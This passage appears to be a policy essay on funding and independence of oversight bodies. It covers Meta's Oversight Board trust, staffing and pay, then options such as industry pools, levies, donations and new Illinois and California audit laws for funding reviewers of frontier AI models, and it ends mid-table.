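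In January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hate speech. Engadget's *The Oversight Board will weigh in on Meta’s new hate speech policies* quotes Mark Zuckerberg's original reason for creating the Board, that Facebook shouldn't make so many important decisions about speech and safety on its own. Critics asked what the Board was for if Meta now made such changes alone. Carozza told Engadget that the Board was already working on the new policy. In April the Board criticised Meta for announcing the changes "in a departure from regular procedure" and for publishing nothing about how they might affect human rights. It also urged Meta to consider their "potential adverse effects".

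The Board hasn't always been so critical. A Platformer story, whose headline described the Board giving Meta "a pass" on anti-trans posts, suggested that the Board's independence might be waning along with its influence. A ruling in Meta's favour doesn't establish this, because the Board might have thought Meta was right. Critics would need to compare many rulings on similar posts from before and after the Board's funding became uncertain.

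The Board's decisions from 2026 to 2028 should be a better test of its independence than its past work, because it now knows that Meta may stop paying. Carozza thanked Meta for its "leadership" in supporting independent scrutiny when announcing the top-up, but that courtesy isn't evidence about the Board's rulings.

### Capture, retaliation or cost-cutting

The public record doesn't show that the Board has been captured, that is, that it has come to protect Meta's interests. The Board attacked one of Meta's most important policy changes within months, and no trustee left between the 2023 and 2025 amendments. The longer period for directing resignations would make capture easier, but only if Meta used it.

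Retaliation is harder to rule out. The Board criticised Meta in April 2025, the restated agreement followed in June, and by April 2026 Meta had cut the Board's funding. Quartz (2026) links the funding announcement to this period of tension. But Meta had already reduced funding from $50 million a year to $30 million in 2024, before it changed its policies and the Board criticised them. Nobody has published a message or named a witness linking the cut to a ruling.

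Cost-cutting is the best-supported explanation. Platformer reports that Meta was looking for savings to help pay for AI infrastructure and was moving safety work from people to automated systems across the company. The Board was one of several things that lost funding. But $30 million a year is very little next to what a company like Meta spends on data centres. Platformer's sources also said that Meta was sending the Board fewer cases and policy questions, which saves little money. Both facts are consistent with Meta no longer seeing much use for the Board.

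So Meta probably lost interest and then looked for savings. This isn't much comfort for anyone designing an oversight body, because a company can lose interest even in a board that has done nothing to provoke retaliation. *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, an article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, describes the Board as existing "at the whim of its creator", which seems about right for its funding beyond 2028.

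### The plan to serve other companies

A second funder would help protect the Board if Meta lost interest, and the Board has been looking for one. In 2019 the trust's purpose covered only Facebook's own content, including Instagram. The August 2023 amendment widened it to "one or more online platforms", and to other bodies that might arise under a law or regulation. Board members now also want to work with generative AI companies, arguing that their years of work on Meta's content rules would be useful. Engadget quotes a former OpenAI researcher who named the Board as an example of the independent governance that AI companies need.

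According to Quartz, which relays Engadget's reporting, Meta hasn't moved forward with this, and the change would require new terms in the Board's governing documents. Under the trust agreement, the trustees need Meta's consent to form a second company or to amend the Board's charter or the trust's purpose. That purpose is currently "content governance", which would plausibly cover rules on what a chatbot may write about suicide or elections, but applying it to tests of whether a model can help with a cyberattack would be a stretch.

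Any American person or company may contribute to the trust without Meta's approval if the corporate trustee accepts in writing. A contributor must also commit that its own platforms intend to follow the Board's decisions on individual posts. But the charter that defines the Board's jurisdiction can't change without Meta, so another company could fund the trust and still not have its cases reviewed.

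One option Platformer's sources mentioned was a complete break, in which the trust would set up a new body to do similar work for other platforms. Meta would have to approve that as well under the current agreement, which has no clause ending Meta's vetoes when it stops paying. So Meta can stop funding the Board and also block it from replacing the money.

Meta may have legitimate reasons for its reluctance. It may not want money it gave for its own review to pay for a rival's, or want staff who have seen its confidential files to work for competitors. Separate budgets and confidentiality rules could deal with both worries, as they do in accounting firms that audit competing banks, so a veto is much broader than Meta needs.

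### Clauses that would have closed the gaps

Better drafting could have prevented most of these problems. Only the gaps over money and other clients have clearly hurt the Board so far.

| Gap | What happened, or could happen | Clause that would close it |
|---|---|---|
| Meta can promise money without paying it in | Meta reportedly cut the Board's funding in 2026 | Meta pays the full sum for each period into the trust when it announces it. Any instalment still unpaid is a debt that the trustees can enforce. |
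| Meta has no duty to add money (section 1.2) | The Board may close after 2028 | Meta can stop funding only with two years' public notice, and must first bring the trust up to two years of the coming budget. |
| Meta can direct trustees to resign without cause (6.2.3) | Trustees may avoid decisions that Meta would dislike | Only a court can remove a trustee, and only for serious misconduct. The other trustees choose the successor. |
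| Meta keeps its vetoes if it stops paying (5.4) | The Board can't easily find other payers | Meta's vetoes over new companies, transfers and amendments end when it gives notice or misses a payment. |
| Meta can swap the trust's assets (3.1) | The fund could end up holding Meta shares | Meta may put in only cash or US Treasury bonds. |
| The trustee may keep the accounts private (6.11) | Outsiders can't tell whether Meta has paid $323m or $383m | The corporate trustee publishes audited accounts every year, with the date and amount of each contribution. |
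| The agreement names no enforcer | Nobody independent is ready to sue | The trustees always keep an enforcer in office whom Meta didn't choose and can't remove. |
| Meta decides what to refer | Referrals slowed in 2026, and Meta withdrew the Ukraine question in 2022 | Meta refers a minimum number of questions each year and can't withdraw one that the Board has accepted. |

Paying in full when Meta announced the commitment would have made the largest difference. If the 2024 commitment was $90 million and Meta had paid all of it into the trust that year, there would have been nothing to cut in 2026 and much less to negotiate. Paying $60 million of it a year or two early would have cost Meta about $9 million, assuming a 10% return.

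Companies are less likely to accept the clause on notice. A company might reasonably refuse to fund a board for two years after deciding it isn't working, and would probably offer a smaller budget in return for the clause. With a budget of $30 million a year, two years' notice could cost up to $60 million. One year might be a fair compromise, since it would still give staff time to finish their cases and the trustees time to look for another funder.

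The clause ending Meta's vetoes would place almost no burden on the company as long as it kept paying. It would also give Meta a mild reason to keep its promises, because it would lose its control over what the Board did next if it stopped.

Meta could close some of these gaps without a new agreement. It can permanently release any of its powers by writing to the trustees, including its right to direct resignations and its vetoes over new companies and transfers. Releasing the swap right takes 30 days' notice, and giving it up entirely might change who pays tax on the trust's income, so Meta would do better to restrict it to cash and Treasury bonds. Changing the payment clauses would require Meta to sign a new promise.

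## Staff, experts and computing: who controls the spending

Meta's trustees can pay for the Oversight Board's work without asking Meta, but a company could offer the same protection and still control what its board gets done. For example, an AI developer could put $71 million into an irrevocable trust for five years of review, then lend the board six of its own employees as staff and run all the board's tests on its own computers. Those employees would eventually return to the developer, where their promotion may depend on a manager who remembers an unwelcome report. A busy engineering team could also delay the board's tests until the model is already on sale. The board's members would still be paid, but they could review only what the developer let them see.

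### What a secretariat does

Under the June 2025 bylaws of Meta's Oversight Board, the secretariat does much of its work before any member votes.

The Board's work starts with choosing cases, because users send it far more appeals than its part-time members could read. A committee of members sets the criteria, such as a case's importance and its value as a precedent. Case managers on the staff apply them, sort the appeals by type of violation and summarise the posts. The committee then chooses by majority vote, and the full Board can overrule it. But members are unlikely to choose a case that the case managers left out.

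A five-member panel receives a statement from the user, along with Meta's history of the case and the reasons for its decision. The panel can ask for more information, but Meta may refuse if it determines that the panel doesn't reasonably need it, or for technical, legal, privacy or safety reasons.

Experts are a panel's main source of information from outside Meta. Panels can consult academics, linguists and other specialists, for example on what a phrase means in a particular region, and can ask advocacy groups for briefs. The executive director, who heads the staff, can also buy research after consulting the lead co-chair.

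The panel then deliberates in private, with a case manager available to take notes, and every member must vote. Members are responsible for writing the decision, though they presumably rely on staff for much of the drafting. The whole Board reviews the draft, and a majority can send the case to a new panel.

The staff publish the final decision and translate it within 21 days. If the decision might reveal personal information about someone who hasn't consented, Meta first has about three days to review it and approve its release, but can't change its substance.

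A board that reviewed AI models would need staff for the same steps, but they would select cases from model releases and incidents, and its experts would include biologists and security specialists. It would also have to work faster than Meta's Board, which allows up to 90 days to select a case and aims to decide it within another 90. If a developer released four models a year, a board that took the full 180 days would finish reviewing one model at about the time the second model after it came out.

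Staff on the company's payroll could weaken the review at any of these steps without hiding anything. For example, a case manager who knew which subjects the company wanted to avoid could write dull summaries of them.

### Staff employed by the trust

Meta's Board avoids most of this problem because its staff work for the trust's own company, Oversight Board LLC. The August 2023 text of the LLC's operating agreement (Oversight Board, 2023) gives the fullest account of who controls the company's spending. The trustees restated that agreement in June 2025, so some details may have changed. The table combines the 2023 text with the newer bylaws.

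| Decision | Who makes it | Meta's part |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing and dismissing the executive director | The LLC's managers, who are the six trustees and, since 2025, the Board's co-chairs | None |
| Hiring staff | The executive director, who consults the managers about senior posts | None |
| Annual budget | The managers | Discusses budget and staffing projections at planning meetings |
| Commissioning research | The executive director, after consulting the lead co-chair | None |
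| Members' contracts and pay | The executive director settles the contracts, and the managers approve payments | Must consent to contract terms on Meta's data |
| Case software and case histories | Meta | Supplies both |

The payment procedure in the 2023 agreement is worth copying because it gave Meta's finance department no opportunity to delay payments. The director drafted a resolution to pay for salaries, rent or research, and the trustees signed it as managers of the LLC. The trust company that handled the LLC's money then had to pay. It could check only whether the LLC had enough money and whether the payment would break laws on sanctions, money laundering or bribery.

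Board members had little say over their staff at that time. The co-chairs could interview candidates for director, but the agreement expressly denied them any right to choose or veto one. Now that the co-chairs are managers too, they help write the budget, review the director's performance, and help appoint or dismiss the director. The Oversight Board's 2024 annual report describes the result as "one unified space for strategy, budget and operations". The change is an improvement because co-chairs sit on cases and can tell when a decision suffered from a lack of research.

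The trustees probably still have the final say over the budget. The six trustees would outvote the three to five co-chairs if each manager had one vote. The managers can also remove a co-chair from that post without a vote of the Board's members. The person would stay on the Board but lose their say over its money.

The director answers to the managers for running the staff, but first to the lead co-chair on the choice and handling of cases. Trustees who disliked a case therefore couldn't properly order the director to drop it, but under the 2023 agreement they could dismiss the director "with or without cause", subject to the director's contract. That power makes it hard for a director to resist pressure. Requiring a stated reason and the consent of most of the co-chairs would be safer. The agreement also allowed a trustee to serve as director, which would have put someone appointed by Meta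 in direct charge of the staff.

Meta has some influence over the LLC through planning meetings. The 2023 agreement required the managers, the director and the co-chairs to meet Meta at least twice a year to discuss staffing, spending and annual goals. They couldn't discuss individual cases, and Meta was there only to provide information. Meta had a decent reason to attend, since it builds the software the Board uses. But Meta would also decide on the next top-up, so a director might hesitate to show the company plans for a large study of a subject it found uncomfortable. The trustees couldn't change the rules for these meetings without Meta's written consent. A new board could tell its funder its total budget and number of staff, but not its research plans.

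The trust agreement published by the Oversight Board also lets Meta carry out a reasonable audit if it has good grounds to suspect fraud, financial misrepresentation or lawbreaking by a trustee or within the LLC, or if it learns of such an allegation. The trustees must cooperate fully. Meta has paid in hundreds of millions of dollars and can fairly expect some protection against theft, but allegations are easy to make, and an outside auditor who reported to the trustees could find the same fraud without Meta's employees going through the Board's records.

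Meta had much more power when the Board was new. While the corporate trustee was also standing in as the individual trustee, Meta could nominate the director, and the corporate trustee had to appoint that person on Meta's terms unless this would break sanctions, money laundering or bribery laws. At that stage, there may be nobody but the company to make the first appointments. But the first director hires the first staff, so the company's influence could outlast the arrangement. Giving the first director a one-year contract, which the independent trustees and members could renew or end, would reduce this risk.

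A separate employer doesn't protect jobs when the total shrinks, as the Board's staff found in 2026.

### A university group as the secretariat

Axon's AI ethics board left its staff work to the Policing Project, a group at New York University. This suited a board that met so rarely, because it didn't need its own payroll or director. The researchers already knew the subject, and Axon couldn't promote or dismiss them. Their employer also had other work, so they were less likely to lose their jobs if Axon closed the board.

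How much this protected the research depends on who paid the Policing Project. If Axon did, it could have declined to renew the contract, leaving the board members with their own fees but no staff. If the university or its donors did, Axon couldn't have withdrawn the money, but the board depended on an outside group staying interested in one company's products. A company can pay for such a group without controlling it, for instance by signing a three-year contract that only the board can end early.

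In 2022, nine members of Axon's AI ethics board resigned over the company's plan for a taser-armed drone intended to stop school shootings. A better-funded secretariat would not have prevented the resignations, because its staff could not have researched a plan they hadn't heard about. A secretariat therefore needs a right to early notice of new products as well as secure salaries.

Axon replaced its board after the resignations. This would be harder for a company with a board like Meta's, because even if most of the members resigned, the LLC would still have its staff, its money and its rules for choosing new members.

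### Members' pay

An Axon board member could earn $15,000 in a year, which would pay for 50 hours of work at $300 an hour, an assumed rate for a senior professional. Reviewing a frontier model might reasonably take each member ten days, or 40 days a year for four releases. At the same rate, those 40 days would cost $96,000 per member, close to the bottom of the six-figure range that Meta's members reportedly earn. High pay for part-time work therefore isn't necessarily a sign that a company is buying goodwill.

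But high pay makes members more dependent on keeping their seats. Members of Meta's Board serve three-year terms, for at most nine years. If a member earns $100,000 a year, each renewal is worth $300,000, and a new member who hopes to serve the full nine years needs two renewals, worth $600,000 in total.

The Oversight Board's bylaws protect its members fairly well. The managers automatically renew members who want to continue and have fulfilled their contracts. They can remove a member early only for breaking the code of conduct, and never because of a decision about content. But the bylaws rank last among the Board's four governing documents when these conflict. The 2023 operating agreement, which ranked above them, let the trustees end a contract or refuse renewal if they decided that a member had not met the responsibilities in the contract, the charter, the bylaws or the agreement itself.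 Trustees who wanted to remove a member might find grounds in any of these four documents. The members' protections would be safer in the trust agreement, which outranks the other three governing documents.

A single six-year term without renewal would remove the incentive and cost no more than two three-year terms. But weaker members would stay on the board longer, and some good candidates wouldn't commit to six years.

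The way a company pays members can also give it leverage. Whoever called the meetings of Axon's board had some control over members' pay, because each member would have lost a $5,000 meeting fee, a third of their pay, if the board had met once a year instead of twice. A fixed annual fee avoids this but also pays members who do nothing. Meta's Board pays a fixed amount each quarter, after its staff confirm that the member has done the work. Under the 2023 agreement, the trustees could refuse this payment only if they found that the member had acted in bad faith or abused the arrangement.

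### Support in kind

Besides funding its Board, Meta provides it with an operations case manager, a policy liaison, legal specialists, a product manager and engineers under the bylaws. It also maintains the Board's case software and the page where users submit appeals. Meta promises "sufficient" resources for this work but says the teams may vary over time.

Meta can also propose changes to the part of the bylaws that contains these promises, but it must consult the Board and get the trustees' consent, which they may not unreasonably withhold. The change needs the agreement of two-thirds of the Board's members only if it would take away an authority the Board already has, which halving the number of engineers who maintain the software probably wouldn't do.

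This hasn't been the Board's main problem, because it can read a disputed post without much help from Meta, and outside experts can explain the context. A board that reviews frontier models is in a weaker position. Before release, it can do almost no testing unless the developer provides the model.

Computing credits are the easiest support for a developer to restrict quietly, because it can limit how fast a board uses them. Suppose a board wants to run 10,000 tests, each using 200,000 tokens, for a total of two billion. If the developer lets it use a million tokens a minute, the tests take about 33 hours. At 50,000 tokens a minute, they take about 28 days. The developer would still have supplied every credit it promised, but a board with three weeks until launch would have to drop about a quarter of its tests.

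Model access raises similar problems. A developer could provide an early version that behaves differently from the one it later releases, or withhold a setting that customers will have. It could also replace the model halfway through testing, which would leave the board with too few results on either model. Sometimes the developer would have a good reason to replace it, such as a security flaw.

Engineers' time may be the hardest support to guarantee. Outside reviewers need someone to explain an error message, connect their software to the developer's systems or confirm which safeguards are switched on. The engineers who can do this are usually also preparing the launch, so they are busiest when the board needs them. An engineer who takes four days to answer a question might be obstructing the review or might just be tired. The board usually can't tell which, so the contract terms should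 apply whatever the reason for the delay.

### Terms that protect the work

A fixed computing entitlement is the most important protection. It should specify more than a sum of money, because the same sum would probably buy fewer tests each year. The developer could promise enough computing to run an agreed set of tests on each new model, with a minimum speed and a start date for access. It would also be useful for the board to have access to the same version and settings as the developer's own safety team, so that it could compare its results with theirs.

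The developer would reasonably object that computing reserved for the board can't serve customers during a busy launch. The contract could let the developer reclaim whatever the board doesn't expect to need, if the board agrees in writing first. It should not let the developer decide this from the board's past usage, since a slow connection would make that usage look low.

The board also needs money to buy computing elsewhere. It could rent servers to run openly available models for comparison and to analyse its results without the developer watching. Once a model is on sale, the board might be able to buy access through a cloud company under another name and check whether customers receive the same model it tested.

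Legal advice should come from the board's own lawyers, since the developer's lawyers work for the other side in any dispute over access or confidentiality. The Oversight Board's 2023 agreement let any single manager hire lawyers or other advisers for any reasonable purpose connected with the LLC's business, agree their fees and have the LLC pay. A manager who suspected that the others were giving in to Meta could get independent advice without winning a vote. A spending cap would prevent abuse, but it should be high enough to cover a real dispute.

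The board should also be free to choose its outside experts. Meta has no right to approve the research its Board commissions, but under the 2023 text a trustee-manager still had to sign for each payment. The trustees could delegate powers to the director, so a board with similar rules could let its director spend an annual research allowance without further signatures. An allowance of $750,000 would cover two engagements at the $375,000 assumed in the earlier budget.

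An AI developer has a stronger case than Meta for checking these experts, because they may see information that would help someone build a weapon or copy the model. But a security check can easily become a veto, so the contract should list the grounds for refusal, such as a current job with a competitor, and require a written answer within five working days. If the developer refused on other grounds or missed the deadline, the board could go ahead.

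The developer's staff can still help the board by answering questions, as long as the board's own employees decide what to test. The contract should name the people responsible for helping the board and set a time limit for their replies, perhaps two working days. The developer's staff shouldn't write summaries for board members or attend deliberations.

None of these terms would make up for lost access to an unreleased model. Cash compensation for late access would be of little use to a board that already has enough money. A better remedy is to extend the board's deadline by one day for each day the developer is late. The developer would then have to delay the release or go ahead without a finished review. The board should have the right to announce which the developer chose, so that the developer couldn't present an unfinished review as complete.

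## Funding paid through a pool, a levy or a third party

An AI developer could give its oversight board secure staff, guaranteed computing and the board's own lawyers, but still be its only source of money. The board would then have to ask the developer for more when its fund ran low. Other arrangements add more payers or put a third party between the payer and the reviewer.

| Arrangement | Who sets the amount | Who picks the reviewer | Who can stop the money |
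|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary industry fund | The companies, by agreement | The fund's administrator | Any company, for its own share |
| Compulsory levy | A regulator or legislature | Depends on the law, and may still be the company | The government |
| Central assignment | The central body | The central body, perhaps by lot | Whoever finances the central body |
| Philanthropy | The donors | The reviewer offers to do the work, and the company agrees to give access | Any donor, for its own share |
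| Public money | The legislature | A government agency | The legislature, usually every year |

### A shared industry fund

AI developers already have a small pooled fund, the AI Safety Fund. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI started it in late 2023 with philanthropic donors including Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn. The four companies also founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety work. According to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, the fund had over $10 million, and the Meridian Institute administered it independently.

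The fund pays for research and new ways of testing models. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*, the fund supported the Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity group SecureBio built to test whether a model could help someone do dangerous work with viruses. The second round of grants drew more than 100 proposals, according to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, which also says Meridian managed the fund only "initially". If payers can replace a pool's administrator, they keep some of the control they appeared to give up.

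This work is useful, but it isn't oversight, because the fund doesn't send anyone to read a developer's files or judge its decision to release a model. The fund is also small. If the four companies had provided the whole $10 million, each would have paid about $2.5 million over two years, a sixth of what one board might cost in a single year. The remaining money will go to narrow research projects, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, so the fund looks more like a one-off gift than a lasting source of income.

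Free-riding may be part of the reason. Suppose six developers split the cost of a $3 million set of biology tests, paying $500,000 each. If one dropped out, the other five would pay $600,000 each, and it could still use the tests once they were public. The Forum names four companies as funders, and neither Meta nor SpaceXAI is among them. Free-riding is easier to deal with among six developers than among six hundred, because everyone can see who hasn't paid. The companies could also agree that nobody has to pay until at least five of them have signed.

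A pool weakens any one company's threat to withdraw, but the companies can still capture it together. None of them wants tests that delay every launch, and if their representatives approve the budget, they may prefer research that causes no trouble. But they are also rivals, and a developer may welcome strict review if the pool runs the same tests on its competitors. The companies that pay should have no seats on the body that chooses the work, and a formula should fix their contributions for several years.

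Competition law limits what rivals can agree on. If developers jointly decided how much to pay evaluators, the evaluators could complain of a buyers' cartel. An agreement on how long everyone's tests should take could look like an agreement to delay products. An administrator can avoid most of these problems by setting the fees itself, billing each company separately and keeping each company's release plans confidential from the others. A fund that a government creates by law carries less legal risk, because the companies don't have to agree on anything.

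### A levy that companies can't refuse

After accounting scandals at Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation that oversees the firms that audit listed companies. It collects a compulsory yearly levy from listed companies and from broker-dealers (firms that trade securities). Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move* puts the 2026 levy at $306 million, of which listed companies pay $280.3 million.

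The levy funds the PCAOB, which inspects auditors' work. Each listed company still hires and pays its own auditor. An AI version could leave developers paying their own evaluators and use a levy to fund rechecks of a sample of the evaluations.

No listed company can cut the PCAOB's budget, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, has to approve it. In January 2026 the SEC approved $362.1 million, 9.4% less than the year before, and the fee fell by 18.4%. CFO Dive reports that the SEC also cut the chair's pay by 52% and the other members' pay by 42%. The PCAOB expects to lose 47 of its 864 staff during the year. The PCAOB (2025) had adopted the same total a month before the SEC approved it, after what Thomson Reuters describes as pressure from the SEC, so the SEC didn't have to overrule the board on that figure. An overseer may therefore cut its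 own budget if it expects the body that approves the budget to cut it.

The SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, has a reasonable argument for the SEC's power over the PCAOB's budget. King & Spalding's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget* (2026) quotes him calling the SEC's oversight, including of the budget, "a crucial check" on the PCAOB's authority over audit firms, and comparing the fee to a tax. A body that set its own levy could charge companies whatever it liked. But a government that controlled the budget could cut it because it disliked the body's findings, and AI developers required to pay could still lobby for a smaller levy.

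A levy on AI developers would probably fall mostly on a few of them. Suppose six companies had revenues of $20 billion, $20 billion, $5 billion, $3 billion, $1 billion and $1 billion. A levy of 0.1% of revenue would raise $50 million a year, and the two largest companies would pay $40 million of that. The total would be nearly enough for six boards of the cheaper kind, which hire outside auditors, at $8.7 million each. In a voluntary pool with the same shares, the budget would fall by 40% if either of the two largest companies left.

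### Assigning the reviewer

A pool can pay reviewers whom the companies still choose, but the researchers who tested pollution audits in Gujarat doubted that this would help much on its own. Under central assignment, an independent body would keep a list of qualified reviewers, remove any with a conflict of interest, pick one at random and pay it a fixed fee. It would also send a different team to repeat some of the tests.

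Random assignment would be difficult for frontier AI because there are few qualified reviewers. If the list had four reviewers and two had other business with the developer, the draw would be between the remaining two. Even so, the developer couldn't be sure of getting the more lenient one. A new team would also need weeks to learn the developer's systems, so it would make sense to assign each reviewer for two or three years. The central body should hold separate draws for biology and cybersecurity, because few firms are good at both.

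The central body would also have to decide which auditors are qualified. A representative of the California Chamber of Commerce told legislators that there are no objective standards for judging the quality of AI auditors, according to a hearing report by Citizen Portal. She was opposing a public register of auditors, but the objection matters more when a central body assigns them, because a company then can't avoid a poor auditor by choosing another.

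Developers might reasonably object to giving an unreleased model to people they didn't choose. The central body could decide whether a security objection was justified, but it couldn't make a developer accept anyone unless a law gave it that power.

### A fee for each case

Appeals Centre Europe used a grant from one company's trust to start a service that several companies now pay for. It is an Irish company with no owners, and it settles disputes between users and social media platforms under the European Union's Digital Services Act. The Oversight Board Trust gave it $15 million, according to Verfassungsblog (2025). The Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán (2025), describes the grant as irrevocable and non-renewable, so the trust couldn't influence the centre with the prospect of a second grant. The centre now charges platforms a fee for each case, while users pay nothing, RTÉ reports.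 Users decide whether to bring a case, so platforms can't avoid review by declining to request it.

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers April 2025 to March 2026, when the centre received more than 24,000 disputes, about 12,400 of them within its remit. It examined the content in nearly 3,000 cases and disagreed with the platform in 59% of them. In another 7,378 cases, 72% of all its decisions, the platform didn't send the content, so the centre ruled for the user by default. Meta sent the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 disputes over suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts. The decisions aren't binding, and the centre often doesn't find out whether a platform has carried them out.

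The fees may not give the centre much independence from Meta either. Facebook and Instagram accounted for 82% of the disputes within its remit, so if the fees are similar for each case, most of its income depends on disputes brought by Meta's users. That income also depends on users knowing the centre exists, and the centre complains that platforms don't tell them clearly enough. TikTok expected to improve its notices by the end of 2025, but didn't answer when the centre's network of dispute bodies asked about them that December.

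Critics have focused on where the first money came from. Compliance Week's *Meta-backed EU appeals body facing conflicts of interest concerns* describes unease about the grant, and Tech Policy Press' *Oversight Board Trust Launches EU Out-of-Court Dispute Settlement Service* reports that three of the centre's seven directors were also trustees of the Oversight Board. Coimisiún na Meán's note describes Meta as having given up control of the trust's assets. That is fair for ordinary spending, but Meta still has a say over who the trustees are. Gradoni and Ortolani write in *Vying for the Scales* that the regulator's file on the centre, which they obtained in heavily redacted form, adds to their concerns.

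The centre's decisions don't suggest that it favours Meta. It overturned 71% of Instagram's decisions to leave up reported posts, compared with 63% of TikTok's and 53% of YouTube's. These rates aren't strictly comparable, because users choose what to appeal. A fee for each case could instead lead a body to favour users, because satisfied users bring more cases. But the centre sided with the platforms in 69% of disputes about misinformation they had left up.

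An AI oversight scheme could charge developers a fee for each major model release. Because the fee would not be triggered by a user bringing a case, a law or contract would have to define a major release, and a developer could save money by describing a new model as an update.

### Donations

METR has shown that donations can pay for serious evaluation of frontier models. Its Frontier Risk Report used models and information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR charged none of them. According to its donation page, METR "does not accept compensation" for assessing the risks of frontier models, and its ban on money from AI companies' employees also covers donations made "at the direction of" an employee. Without that wording, an employee with valuable shares might ask a foundation to make the gift instead.

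METR says in *Why donate?* that independent funding lets it pursue the research it thinks most promising. But donors influence which subjects evaluators cover. A donor worried about human extinction will probably fund tests for bioweapons risks before tests of whether a chatbot gives bad medical advice. Bak-Coleman objects to the ties between evaluators, their funders and AI companies partly because of this kind of influence.

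Donors can have financial interests too. Tallinn, who helped pay for the AI Safety Fund, was an early investor in Anthropic. A ban on employees' donations alone wouldn't exclude an investor, so an evaluator should also ask donors what investments they hold. METR's policy is to disclose in its reports any conflict of interest it can't remove, which at least lets readers judge for themselves.

A donor can also lose interest, as Meta seems to have done with its Board. An evaluator can reduce this risk by taking no more than a fifth of its budget from any one donor and asking for multi-year commitments. It would then need at least five donors, and its staff would spend more time raising money.

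### Public money

Public money avoids the commercial conflict of interest because it doesn't come from a company with a product to launch. But governments have their own interests, such as wanting domestic AI companies to succeed, and most decide their spending every year. The gap between the American and British testing institutes' budgets shows how much funding depends on which government provides it.

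The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and motor manufacturers jointly fund the Health Effects Institute, an American research body that studies the health effects of air pollution. Joint funding makes it harder for either side to dismiss the results as the other's propaganda. The arrangement has lasted, and the institute's *2025 HEI Annual Report* (2025) describes a record of more than 45 years.

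Joint funding doesn't protect such a body from a government that wants to spend less. The president's 2026 budget proposed cutting the EPA by $4.98 billion, more than half of its funding, according to the American Thoracic Society's *Senate Appropriations Committee Provides Small Increase for NIH, Cut for CDC*. The Senate committee's bill would cut $479 million, about 5%. These figures cover the whole agency, not the institute, but a body that depends on the agency has to plan for either cut.

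If developers funded an AI institute on this model by matching public money dollar for dollar, a $10 million government cut would cost the institute $20 million. The developers should promise a minimum sum that doesn't fall when the government cuts its funding.

### Who pays under the new state audit laws

Illinois and California passed AI auditing laws in 2026, but neither state set up a funding pool or assigned auditors. The developer chooses the auditor and can pay it.

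Illinois's law is the first in any state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires developers of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the act's rules, including the requirement to comply with its own published safety framework. The developer can't make the payment or its amount depend on the audit's result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other.

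This rules out bribes and bonuses but leaves the developer with most of its leverage over the auditor. The act sets no minimum fee, and a developer can replace its auditor the following year without giving a reason. The act also doesn't define "financial interest", so it isn't clear whether a joint business venture between the two would count. But the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it, so replacing a critical auditor wouldn't hide the auditor's findings unless they were redacted.

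The penalties are small for companies of this size. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, and fines are capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The maximum first fine is about the estimated price of a moderate audit.

California's SB 813 gives a state agency until January 2028 to develop rules for designating expert auditors as "independent verification organizations", but doesn't require any company to hire an auditor, according to the signed text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). These organisations may take payment "at reasonable market rates" from a company they assess, as long as it doesn't depend on the result, and must report relevant changes in their funding every year. The criteria bar operational or management dependence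 on the company, but bar financial relationships only if they affect an auditor's judgement. An organisation might therefore get nearly all its income from one developer and still qualify.

A California Assembly analysis shows that an earlier draft would have given the job to a new state commission, and GovBuddy's summary of that version mentions fees to cover the commission's costs. The signed law includes neither the commission nor the fees.

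California's AB 1405 includes a small levy, but auditors pay it. Under the text published by CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), anyone who conducts an audit of the AI controls that state law requires must register from 2029. The yearly fee can't exceed the state's reasonable costs of running the scheme. If those costs were $1 million and 20 auditors split them equally, each would pay $50,000, which would matter far more to a small nonprofit than to a large accounting firm. A nonprofit that charged nothing for its audits would still have to register.

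Under AB 1405, auditors can accept reasonable pay from the company they audit and still count as independent. The law bars them from evaluating their own work and from using staff who worked on the same subject at the company within the past year. An earlier version also banned auditors from taking a job with the company for a year after the audit, but the final law only bars them from seeking or accepting one during the audit.

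### When a pool is better than one company's trust

A pool is a better choice than a trust when a law makes every developer pay and someone other than the developer picks its reviewer. No developer could then defund or replace its reviewer, and even developers that don't want oversight would have to pay for it, whereas a trust depends on a company volunteering.

A voluntary pool can be less secure than a trust. With $71 million in an irrevocable trust, a board that spends $15 million a year could work for five years whatever its company thought of it. Six developers that each promised a pool $15 million a year would offer more money, but they could all stop paying after the first year. They might well stop together, since a fall in demand for AI would hurt all of them.

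Pools also suit work that boards would otherwise duplicate, such as writing tests. In the illustrative budget for a single board, biology and cybersecurity specialists cost $3 million a year. If half of that went on writing tests, six boards would spend $9 million a year on six similar sets, while a pool could write one set for $1.5 million. Pools are less suited to deciding whether a developer followed its own release procedure, because the reviewers need to know the company well and be there when managers make decisions. A standing board with its own trust can do this better than a team that a pool sends for a few weeks.

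A developer's own trust could pay the $3.8 million a year for the board's members, secretariat, lawyers and security, while a levy paid for testing. The levy money could go into a second irrevocable trust several years before it was needed, with trustees whom no developer appoints. Tests already funded could then continue even if a later government ended the levy. If the developer let its own trust run out, the pool's testers could still examine its next model, provided the law required the developer to give them access.

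## How oversight at frontier AI companies is funded today

Even under the new state audit laws, each frontier developer mostly decides how to pay the people who check it. Outsiders can judge these arrangements if they ask for documents instead of assurances.

### A test for outsiders

Outsiders can ask the company about each decision on an oversight body's money. Outsiders can also ask how long the body could operate on the money it already holds, and how much of this the public can check.

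| Question | Document that would answer it | A bad answer |
|---|---|---|
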